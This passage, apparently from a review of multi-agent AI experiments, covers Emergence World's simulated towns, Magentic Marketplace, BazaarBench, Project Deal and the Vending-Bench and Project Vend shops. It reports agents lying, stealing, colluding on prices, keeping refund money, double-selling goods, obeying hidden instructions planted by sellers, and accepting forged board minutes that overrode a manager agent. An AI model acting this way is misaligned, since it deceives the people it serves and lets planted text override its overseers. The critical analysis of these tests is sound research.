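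The Claude agents also had more time to lie. All ten survived the full fifteen days, while the Grok town lasted about four. The daily rates were nearly the same, at a little over one confirmed lie in the Claude town and one in the Grok town. Lies about money are also the easiest to confirm. Half of the flags in the Gemini town were for claims that couldn't be checked against any record, such as an agent's boast that it had rewritten the ledger. If all nine uncheckable statements in the mixed town were lies, that town would have 21 and the Claude town would no longer have the most.

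Even the figure of 18 overstates how widespread the problem was. An agent that sends the same false plea to five others produces five flags. Akkil and colleagues estimate that the 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. But the classifier probably missed some lies. It received only the first 300 characters of each action's details, technical failures left up to 200 actions unclassified in each of two towns, and the researchers checked only the statements it had flagged.

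The timing of the lies is perhaps the most useful result. All 29 of the classifier's flags in the Claude town came after the first nine days. Akkil and colleagues argue that the towns had diverged within a week, so early records might predict how a long deployment will end. That may hold for crime and survival, but an inspector who left the Claude town after a week would have reported no crimes and no lies.

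Most attempts at bribery and vote-buying went no further than an offer. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but there were only two confirmed trades across all five towns. In one, two agents voted for each other's proposals without exchanging credits. In the other, the recipient publicly rejected and returned the payment. The researchers found no completed bribe. Private deals in the Hierarchical Game by Seyedin and colleagues also usually fell through, so the number of corrupt offers in a log is a poor measure of how much influence anyone bought.

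### Bad company

Akkil and colleagues' most ambitious conclusion, drawn from the mixed town, is that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it. They call this *normative drift*. It implies that a model that behaves well among copies of itself may behave badly among other models. If they are right, testing each model separately cannot show that a mixture of them is safe.

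| Agent | Model | Violence | Thefts | Arsons | Total | Share of its actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Gemini | 77 | 9 | 28 | 114 | 7.8% |
| Mira | Gemini | 66 | 11 | 25 | 102 | 3.1% |
| Blackbox | Grok | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1.4% |
| Horizon | GPT-5-mini | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2.0% |
| Anchor | Gemini | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Kade | Claude | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.07% |
| Anvil | Grok | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
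| Spark | GPT-5-mini | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Genome | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Lovely | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

*Violations by each agent in the mixed town.*

Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 violations, or 91 per cent. Both ran on Gemini, and Akkil and colleagues argue that violation rates depend on the model rather than the role. But Anchor also ran on Gemini and committed only three. Anchor was less active than the other two, but its rate per action was still a fifth of Mira's and a thirteenth of Flora's. Its role does not explain the difference either, because its instructions are to manufacture conflict and they recommend "physical confrontations", which should have made it the worst of the three.

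The relationship between Flora and Mira may be a better explanation. Avaz reports that the two became a romantic couple and set fire to buildings together. Two agents that approve of each other's crimes may go much further than either would alone. The agents would still have influenced each other's behavior, but as one pair running the same model rather than through norms spreading across a mixed population.

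The change in the Claude agents is much smaller than the phrase "normative drift" suggests. Their violation rate rose from zero in their own town to 0.04 per cent in the mixed one, which is 3 acts out of 8,168. Kade committed all three in one dispute with Flora. On the tenth day, after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the library, Kade intimidated Flora once and stole from Flora twice. Emergence AI wrote in its post that Claude-based agents adopted intimidation and theft, but Lovely, the other Claude agent, took about 4,000 actions in the same town without a violation.

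Kade had a clean record over 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At its mixed-town rate of 3 violations in 4,122 actions, it would have had such a record by chance about a quarter of the time. The other nine agents in the Claude town committed no crimes either, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the group. But nobody in that town burned down Kade's home, so Kade may have had the same disposition in both towns and been provoked in only one. The platform lets researchers stage shocks, so they could burn down Kade's home in the Claude town and see whether it retaliates. If it does, its neighbours' norms do not explain its clean record.

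By contrast, Claude agents had fewer confirmed lies in the mixed town than in their own. The Claude town had the most confirmed lies of any town, but none of the 12 in the mixed town came from a Claude agent. All four flags against Claude agents there were false alarms, in which the agent had openly offered credits for a vote. If living with other models had made the Claude agents behave worse in general, one would expect them to lie more.

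The largest change was in Grok's agents, which broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent, while GPT-5-mini's hardly changed. Akkil and colleagues attribute Grok's fall to the restraining influence of a "low-violation majority". But when they praise the research that the two Claude agents published in the same town, they describe the Claude agents' neighbours as a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, because eight of the ten agents committed few violations or none.

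Retaliation could also explain the fall. In the Grok town, violence began within hours, when Blackbox punched Anchor and Anchor punched back. Among ten Grok agents, almost every victim was likely to hit back. The mixed town had only three Grok agents, and many victims ran on models that did not hit back, so a fight could end after one punch. In that case, the Grok agents' behavior would still depend on the agents around them, but their view of what was acceptable would not have changed. Their professions may also have contributed, because the mixed town's Grok agents held only three of the ten professions, while the Grok town's rate covers all ten. Comparing the same three characters in both towns would remove that difference.

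Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had run its course or that the population had begun to restrain itself. Emergence AI's post instead attributes the change to the deaths of seven agents by that point. One of them was Mira, which had committed 102 violations. The vote to delete Mira passed only because Mira voted for it, a choice it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

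Akkil and colleagues report a Gini coefficient of 0.59 for credits among the three survivors of the mixed town, compared with 0.48 in the Claude town, and describe the mixed town as the most unequal of the three towns with survivors. The gap is wider than it looks, because the largest possible value is 0.67 for three agents and 0.9 for ten. For three agents, a Gini of 0.59 means that the richest held about nine-tenths of all credits, which agents need to buy the energy to stay alive. But that agent had no extra power at the town hall. If the 70 per cent rule counts only living agents, two votes out of three fall short, so any survivor can block a proposal.

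### Two totals for one town

Euronews (2026) and other outlets reported 352 crimes in the mixed town, a figure from the company's post. The paper reports 237. Both the post and the paper describe one representative run over the same fifteen days, and neither explains the difference.

The counts may differ because they use different definitions of crime. Emergence AI's code repository, *Emergence World*, includes intimidation in its crime indicator, while the paper's formal definition does not. However, the paper's count of 237 includes at least one act of intimidation, Kade's. The company may also have counted failed attempts, which the paper leaves out. Antena 3's *Un experiment șocant arată cum agenții AI se îndrăgostesc*, a Romanian news report, describes the Grok town's thefts as attempts, but that is thin evidence of how the company counted.

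Some events may also have been logged twice. The paper's breakdown lists 28 arsons by Flora, but its account of Flora's campaign lists 56, which is twice as many and one more than the breakdown shows for the entire town. Counting every arson twice would add 55 crimes and leave 60 unexplained. Until someone recounts the log, 237 is the better figure for the mixed town because it is the only total with a breakdown by agent. Comparing it with the 683 crimes in the Gemini town is less reliable, because that figure comes from the post and may follow the broader count.

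### How far to trust one run

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that its overall character stayed the same while the numbers varied. They publish one representative run per town, without stating how many others there were or how they chose it. A single run can show that something is possible, such as a peaceful agent retaliating, but not how often it happens. Small counts from single runs, like Kade's three acts, are especially unreliable. The researchers make no statistical claims about which model is best and describe their observations as illustrations.

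The experiment used cheaper models because running agents continuously for fifteen days is expensive. It used "Fast", "Flash" and "mini" models instead of their makers' best, and a version of Grok without extended reasoning. The GPT-5-mini agents' failure to keep themselves alive may be better evidence of how a small model plans than of how a stronger OpenAI model would govern. According to Avaz, Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, has also stressed that the results do not directly predict what would happen in the real world.

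Emergence AI has a commercial interest in the findings. Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026) describes it as a company founded to build trustworthy autonomous AI, and Emergence AI ends its own post by calling for "formally verified safety architectures" as a foundation for future systems. It may well be right about that, but it also designed the town, wrote the ambiguous prompts, defined the indicators and chose which runs to publish. To its credit, it published enough of the prompts and tables for outsiders to find the inconsistencies, and it has promised to release the logs.

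A second season followed with newer models. The repository lists Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a reasoning version of Grok 4.2 as the planned line-up. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that the season ran for 16 days in seven towns, and that the researchers staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to delete another agent. Agents in the first season had the same power. Barkley doesn't say how many of the seven towns held such a vote, or whether the agents had any record they could have checked before voting.

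## Magentic Marketplace: who decides in a market of buying and selling agents

The residents of Emergence World governed themselves by constitution and vote. Nobody votes or holds office in a market, but something still determines who sells to whom. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Microsoft, describes an open-source environment in which AI agents do all the buying and selling. This market resembles a small, closed version of the sandbox economy that Tomašev and colleagues proposed. It uses no real money and has no contact with outside businesses.

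### One purchase, from search to payment

One sample customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant agent writes a search query, and the market's software returns a page of ten businesses whose menus seem to match. The results give names and descriptions, so the assistant messages some of the restaurants to ask about prices and amenities, and each restaurant's service agent answers. A restaurant that wants the order sends a proposal listing the items, quantities and prices. The assistant completes the purchase by paying for one proposal.

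Only assistants can search and pay, and only service agents can send proposals, so a business cannot look for customers or make anyone buy. The customer's assistant therefore has sole formal authority over each purchase.

The researchers generated all the customers and businesses artificially. The small version has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one has 100 customers and 300 businesses. One set of businesses sells Mexican food and another offers contractors' services. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two amenities. The researchers built about three businesses around each customer's order, only some of which meet the whole request. They ran each experiment five times, with models that included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models.

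### What a purchase is worth

A customer's utility from a purchase is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

where *V* is what it is worth to the customer to have the whole request met, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items.

If a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, *V* is $22. A restaurant that offers the plate for $9 but lacks the live music the customer asked for scores $0 − $9 = −$9, while one that charges $12 and meets every request scores $22 − $12 = $10. The rule is harsh, since many people would be happy with cheaper flautas and no live music, but it rewards assistants for asking questions before they pay.

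Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. Bansal and colleagues compared the welfare the agents achieved with the results of three shortcuts: choosing a random business that sells the items, the cheapest business that sells them, or a random business that meets the whole request. The optimum is the cheapest business that meets the whole request. With ordinary search, the proprietary models beat the first two shortcuts. With "perfect search", which gave each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also beat the third and came close to the optimum. None of the comparisons involved a person using a website, so they do not show whether agents shop better than the people they would replace.

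### Three results or a hundred

Welfare fell as the lists of search results grew longer, even though a software agent can read a hundred results without getting tired. The table uses approximate figures from Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the same research, in which optimal welfare is about 2,200, or $22 per customer.

| Assistant's model | Welfare, 3 results | Welfare, 100 results | Messages per customer, 100 results |
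|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,000 | 1,100 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,850 | 1,700 | 5–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,800 | 600 | 10–15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,700 | 1,350 | over 110 |
| GPT-4o | 1,550 | 1,450 | 5–10 |

*Consumer welfare in the larger restaurant market, by the number of search results.*

Microsoft also gives GPT-5's final figure as 1,400, but 1,100 fits the 44 per cent fall that Bansal and colleagues report. The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which may have hurt its performance.

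Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were available. Gemini contacted far more, and its welfare still fell. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list includes more unsuitable businesses, so the first proposals to arrive are more likely to be poor. This matters because the assistants don't wait for better proposals.

### The first offer usually wins

To test whether the assistants wait for later offers, the researchers recorded which of three proposals each one accepted. Averaged over restaurants and contractors, GPT-4o took the first every time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 93.3 per cent of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 86.7 per cent. GPT-4.1 was the most open to later offers, taking the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent in the contractor market. Waiting does not reduce utility under the formula, so an assistant told to maximise utility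 gains nothing by hurrying.

Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first. That range is imprecise, and GPT-4.1's ratio of 4.5 falls outside it. The published percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each is probably based on 15 purchases or a small multiple of 15. Even with a sample that small, 14 out of 15 is far more than the five expected by chance.

In a talk accompanying *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal summarised the result as "Speed beats quality". The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the published account mentions no difference in quality between the three proposals. In the companion test of list order, the three businesses were identical. If the proposals were identical too, speed only decided between equal offers, and taking the first one did the customer no harm.

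The welfare results also suggest that the assistants compare offers to some extent. An assistant that always took the first suitable offer would do about as well as the third shortcut, a random choice among businesses that meet the whole request. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini did better than this shortcut. They may have compared prices in conversation before any formal proposal arrived, or the search may have listed the cheapest business first. To measure how strongly an assistant favors speed over quality, the researchers could make the first proposal steadily worse until the assistant stopped accepting it.

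Newer models still bargain poorly. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), a buyer's agent negotiates with a single seller, which opens with a price above the buyer's limit. The agent's score is the share of the bargaining range it wins for the buyer. If the seller would accept $60 and the buyer would pay up to $100, a price of $98 scores 0.05. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always closed the deal but scored close to zero. Explicit instructions to advocate for the buyer raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.12. These results are evidence of weak bargaining rather than of a preference for the first offer, because there were no rival sellers.

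Training may help more than instructions. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers opened with nearly identical bids of about $10. Before training, the seller's agent dealt only with the first buyer, although the third could have paid $40.11. After training, it quoted all three a high price and concentrated on the one that raised its bid sharply. This single pair of transcripts suggests that training can change the agent's habit of dealing only with the first buyer.

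### What the order of a list can decide

In Magentic Marketplace, a business's position in the list mattered much less than its speed. The strongest models chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the one listed last in 57.1 per cent of restaurant searches and 66.7 per cent of contractor searches.

Order can matter more when agents choose from a list without talking to the sellers. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices between real New York hotels. Five models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, took the first option at least 88 per cent of the time, whatever the hotels were like. A website could decide nearly all of these models' bookings by controlling the order of the list. The other 23 models responded to differences between the hotels but gave weight to different features. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms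 at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, so the choice of model can determine the purchase before any seller or website influences it.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), shopping agents chose the first option in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials. When two products were identical and cost the same, agents on every model nearly always took the first. How much more they would pay for the first product depended on how sensitive the model was to price. That premium measures the advantage in money, which the speed experiment does not do.

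### Authority or market influence

A business that answers first has no formal authority over the purchase, but it can win the sale. The assistant resembles the overloaded boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has the right to refuse proposals but approves whatever arrives. If effective authority means any influence over the outcome, the fast business has it. But a business with low prices would have it too, which makes that definition too broad to be useful.

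A more useful test of authority is whether the business could have offered the customer a worse deal and still won the sale. A cheap restaurant wins because its offer is good, and it loses the sale if it raises its price too far. A fast restaurant would have something closer to authority if assistants accepted its offer even when a better one would have arrived seconds later. Until someone runs the experiment with unequal offers, "market influence" is the safer description of the advantage speed gives.

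Control over search more plausibly counts as authority. The market's software determines which businesses an assistant can find, and neither side can appeal. This formal power to allocate attention has large effects. The welfare of Claude Sonnet 4's customers fell by two-thirds when the list grew from 3 results to 100. Magentic Marketplace's search program is fixed and has no stake in which business wins, but a commercial platform would have a stake if it sold its own products or charged for a high position.

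*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) assumes, based on earlier research, that a top position adds 1.30 to a product's appeal to buyers, while differences in quality and price account for only about 0.15. Whoever ranked the products for such buyers would decide most sales. However, Kireyev's results suggest that these numbers exaggerate how much position influences stronger models.

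Manipulation is the clearest way for a business to take control of an assistant's choice. Bansal and colleagues let businesses put false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about competitors or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but not the most aggressive hidden instructions. Hidden instructions could redirect every payment by GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B to the manipulating business. An assistant that obeys such an instruction lets the seller decide, although the rules still give the assistant the sole right to choose. The evidence on GPT-4.1 conflicts. The paper describes it as resistant, but a caption in Microsoft's account describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini.

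### Reputation and broken promises

Magentic Marketplace has no ratings or refunds, and its agents do not remember or learn from earlier purchases. A restaurant that misleads a customer therefore loses nothing later, and a fast one cannot gain a lasting advantage. In a real market, restaurants would sometimes lose business for misleading customers, and fast ones would sometimes keep their lead.

Adding reputations may not be enough to keep sellers honest. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied sellers that, like mechanics, know better than their customers what the customers need. Repeated dealings over 16 rounds did little to help because the AI customers did not enforce honesty. For some types of seller, a reputation system reduced overcharging but increased unnecessary treatment.

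*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents, public ratings and goods drawn from a sample of eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, a model under test took over 20 of the agents, and the market ran for another week. Accepting an offer did not reserve the item, so a seller could promise one tablet to two buyers, and a buyer with an accepted offer had no control over whether the item arrived. All five tested models tried to double-sell items under ordinary instructions that included being truthful. Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of attempts from 71 to 107, although the agents were not instructed to break the rules.

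When Wang and colleagues told the tested agents to exploit other traders, simulated weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from sales of things the sellers had never owned. The gain almost disappeared when they recalculated earnings as if buyers had refused every bad item that an inspection would have revealed. Agents then earned $17.65 without the instruction and $18.18 with it. This calculation assumes that inspections always work and that buyers always act on them, which is optimistic given how little AI customers enforced honesty in the other market.

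### Sixty-nine people and their belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 in which agents traded the real possessions of 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then negotiated in a chat channel, each with a budget of $100. Nobody could approve or stop a deal, so the agents both had the right to decide and made the decisions. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods. One employee received the same model of snowboard that he already owned.

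The company ran four versions of the market at once, and participants did not know which one was real until the end. In the real version and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. In these two mixed markets, where no goods changed hands, Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. Across all four versions, Opus agents sold the same item for an estimated $2.68 more and bought it for $2.45 less, which is substantial given the median price of $12.

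The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance. Instructions to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices. In Microsoft's later test, instructions also did little to improve a buyer's deal.

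Project Deal cannot confirm or refute the advantage of speed, because its software chose at random which agent acted next. At least one seller benefited from more than one offer, when an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. The trial had no known optimum, so nobody can say how much value the agents missed. Anthropic describes it as a pilot with volunteers, and colleagues trading small items such as ping-pong balls have less reason to cheat than strangers. Other markets could also copy the random turns, and Magentic Marketplace would be an easy place to test whether they make assistants compare more offers.

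## Project Vend: from a simulated business to a real shop with an AI manager

Anthropic ran a trial with real goods, Project Vend, before Project Deal. In early 2025 the company let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office, at first alone and later under a second agent that acted as its manager. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built the shop and had already published a simulation of the same kind of business, so Project Vend is a rare chance to follow one task from a simulation into a pilot. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies.

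### A vending machine without people

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots, and charges it $2 a day. The agent searches the web for suppliers, emails them orders, sets prices and waits for deliveries. A language model writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about each firm. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather, the day of the week and the range of products, without simulating individual customers. For physical jobs such as restocking, the agent gives instructions to a sub-agent, which stands in for a human helper.

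A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, well above the $844 one person scored in a five-hour session. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

*AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending simulation, points out that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed. The transcripts are more informative. Failures usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. An agent tried to restock on the morning its goods were due, before they had arrived, and received an error. A person would have checked again later, but in one run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Each task was easy, but over a long run the agents rarely recovered from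 an early misunderstanding.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that full memories caused these breakdowns. Across nine models, the day on which sales stopped barely correlated with the day on which the memory filled (*r* = 0.167). But that figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without it, the published averages give a correlation of 0.81, although this could simply mean that some models get through more simulated days per message. Better evidence for their view is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled.

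### A fridge with real customers

The first office shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes about a month of trading under Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *Reality*, a Latent Space interview from June 2026, Andon Labs founders Backlund and Petersson explain that they reused almost all the code from the simulation and finished the first version in about three days.

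Parts of the shop were still simulated. Claudius could not send real emails, and Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler without telling it. But the goods, money and customers were real, and customers could talk to Claudius on Slack, a workplace chat service.

Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and reordered stock when it ran low. Its worst mistakes came from conversations with customers, who talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking costs. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. An employee pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount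 codes, but was offering them again within days.

Requests for odd items came to dominate the real shop, though the founders had expected an agent that would study sales figures and pick better snacks. This did not show up in the simulation because its buyers could not request items that weren't in the machine.

One episode did resemble the simulated breakdowns. On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. When people questioned this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after settling on the false explanation that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic could not explain what triggered the episode.

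Other shops had similar trouble. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of over $14,000. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. One agreed to sell a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000.

### A manager over the shopkeeper

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), better tools and a chief executive, a second agent named Seymour Cash, to pressure it to make money. A third agent, Clothius, made branded clothing and other merchandise. Anthropic's December account of this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), describes a division of powers roughly as follows.

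| Power | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Research products and suppliers, quote prices, deal with customers | Claudius |
| Set sales targets and require reports | Seymour Cash |
| Approve or refuse lenient treatment of customers | Seymour Cash |
| Design and order merchandise | Clothius |
| Make final purchases, stock the shelves, reinstate or remove the manager | People at Anthropic and Andon Labs |

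*Formal authority in the second phase of Project Vend.*

The AI manager, Seymour Cash, told Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and to set no price that left a margin below 50 per cent. After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager refused over a hundred requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many.

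A refund can cost far more than a discount. If a shop selling $10 items gives 100 discounts of 25 per cent and 20 full refunds in a month, it loses $450 in revenue. If it then gives 20 discounts and 60 refunds the next month, it loses $650, though someone counting only discounts would think the manager had become stricter. Anthropic has not published the actual amounts, and some of the extra refunds may reflect more sales, since the business was expanding to New York and London. Still, Anthropic concedes that the shop may have started making money in spite of its manager.

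### Why the manager was not an independent check

In the August report, Andon Labs describes a deployment in which Claudius and another operating agent reported to a chief executive. In months of work, neither agent tried to overrule or sidestep the chief executive. Its formal authority was effective in that its decisions stood, but there were problems with how it reached them.

An approval rate of eight in nine could mean that the manager was signing whatever it received, or that Claudius had learned which requests would fail and stopped making them. The conversations are stronger evidence for the first explanation. The founders say that Seymour Cash would begin by defending the margin, Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation, and the manager would agree to an exception. After enough of these exchanges, the two held the same view. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded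 boss similarly relies on what her subordinate has found out, but Claudius was also pleading for the customer.

Anthropic blames the shared model, which gave both agents the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, neither agent objected, and a member of staff had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Some nights the agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. The founders suspect that long private conversations like these are also to blame, because they fill the agents' contexts with each other's messages until both revert to the helpful assistants they were trained to be.

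If the problem comes from the model, the manager should run on a different one, and if it comes from the long conversations, the two agents should talk less. Anthropic reports testing neither remedy. Changing the model may not be enough, since managers in the Hierarchical Game that ran on a different model from their workers apparently never used their powers to punish or reward.

The manager also made basic errors of its own, including in the finances it was supposed to monitor. In one published message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap was $12,350.80, a difference of $63.55.

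Reminders about profit could work when they came from people, whose view of the business did not depend on the agent's. Andon Labs found that an employee or a friendly customer could get an agent to act sensibly again by asking whether a plan was feasible. In one case, an agent had promised a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After a customer warned about its finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

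### Checklists and cost prices

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time. Its quotes became higher and its delivery dates later, but both were more realistic. The tools also helped. The inventory system always displayed what Claudius had paid for each item, so Claudius was less likely to sell at a loss by accident. Payment links let it collect money before ordering anything. A separate system tracked customers and orders.

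Most of these changes brought in facts from outside the two agents' conversation. For example, a customer's appeal for sympathy doesn't change the price on a supplier's web page. The manager, by contrast, mostly added a second opinion from the same model. Clothius was also more useful than the manager, and Anthropic attributes this partly to a clear separation of roles. Clothius had its own work, and Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

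Weeks with a loss became rare, but it is unclear from the published record how much each change contributed. Over the same period, the models improved, the prompts became firmer, and Anthropic's employees grew tired of pressing for deals. The procedure was only an instruction in the prompt, so Claudius could in principle have ignored it.

The improvements did not protect the manager's position either, and the agents' own rules did not settle who was in charge. Before Seymour Cash took office, Claudius held a vote on what to call the new chief executive. One employee claimed without evidence that his whole part of the organisation supported the name "Big Dawg", then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir", after a colleague, Mihir. Claudius then announced that Mihir himself had won the post. Anthropic reports that the project's overseers had to take control back, while the founders recall that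 the human chief executive resigned the next day.

### A forged board in the newsroom

In mid-November 2025, Anthropic let the *Wall Street Journal* try the shop. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine for the newspaper, described the three-week trial in an article that To Vima republished. The first version of Claudius had no manager and ran on the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a few people used it. After Stern opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists, one of them persuaded Claudius, over more than 140 messages, to hold a day of free goods. Another cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero and approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, which it gave away. By then the business was more than $1,000 in debt.

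After a week, the newsroom received the version with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. The manager ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts. Then Katherine Long, the reporter behind the 140 messages, produced a document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring joy to the newspaper's staff. She added minutes of a fictitious board meeting, according to which the board had suspended the manager's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, who accepted it after a long discussion with Claudius, and everything became free again.

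Long invented a board with authority over the manager, and both agents accepted a customer's file as proof that it existed. This meant she didn't have to win an argument about any particular price. The manager's authority rested on written instructions, so other text could override it. A payment system that refused any price below cost would have kept enforcing that limit whatever the supposed board decided.

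Andon Labs had already seen warning signs of this. Its August report mentions an agent that set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. In another incident, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and convinced an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to make the final purchase. However, the PlayStation did reach the newsroom, so human involvement in purchasing does not stop every bad order.

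Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to Stern that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because its *context window*, the text a model can take in at once, had filled up. Andon Labs' founders later gave the same reason for the breakdowns in Vending-Bench, despite the doubts in their own paper. A full context window may have contributed to what happened in the newsroom, but the forged minutes are enough to explain it, since Claudius had no reliable way to tell who its superiors were.

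### The shops of 2026

In the June 2026 interview, the founders reported that Seymour Cash and Claudius were still working together, now on a newer Sonnet model. The manager had taken over new projects, such as a box of surprise items, while Claudius handled daily requests and no longer quoted such low prices. The agents could also buy from Amazon themselves. In one exchange, Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because the manager would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout, missed the message and reported the purchase immediately afterwards. Seymour Cash complained that this was the third time. The founders gave no figures for this period, so it is unknown whether the manager now checks Claudius's decisions better. The new division of labour mostly reduces the need for such checks.

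Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of people. According to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and pricing at Andon Market in San Francisco, while human attendants serve customers and fill the shelves. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna as in effect the store's chief executive. Luna's formal authority is limited, though. Fortune (2026) reports that the two full-time workers it hired are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. At a café, a lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers.

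The real shops have in turn changed the simulation. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the benchmark adds dishonest suppliers and delivery problems based on experience with real deployments. In a competitive version, several agents run rival machines and can email each other. Agents in these simulations now show the opposite fault from the office shop's excessive generosity, and a manager that restrains generosity would be little use against it. The founders found that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a simulated customer a refund and then kept the money, and that it repeatedly tried to fix prices with competitors. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

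### The simulation compared with the shops

The next table compares the original Vending-Bench with what happened in real shops in 2025. "Missed" means the designers could have included something similar but did not. The last group depended on real people or real stakes.

| | What happened in the shops | What Vending-Bench contained |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | Profits were unreliable over long periods | Every model had runs that failed |
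| Predicted | Claudius claimed to be a person and tried to email the security team | Agents built elaborate stories on small errors, such as the report to the FBI |
| Missed | Customers talked agents into discounts, gifts and sales below cost | A sales formula that could not bargain |
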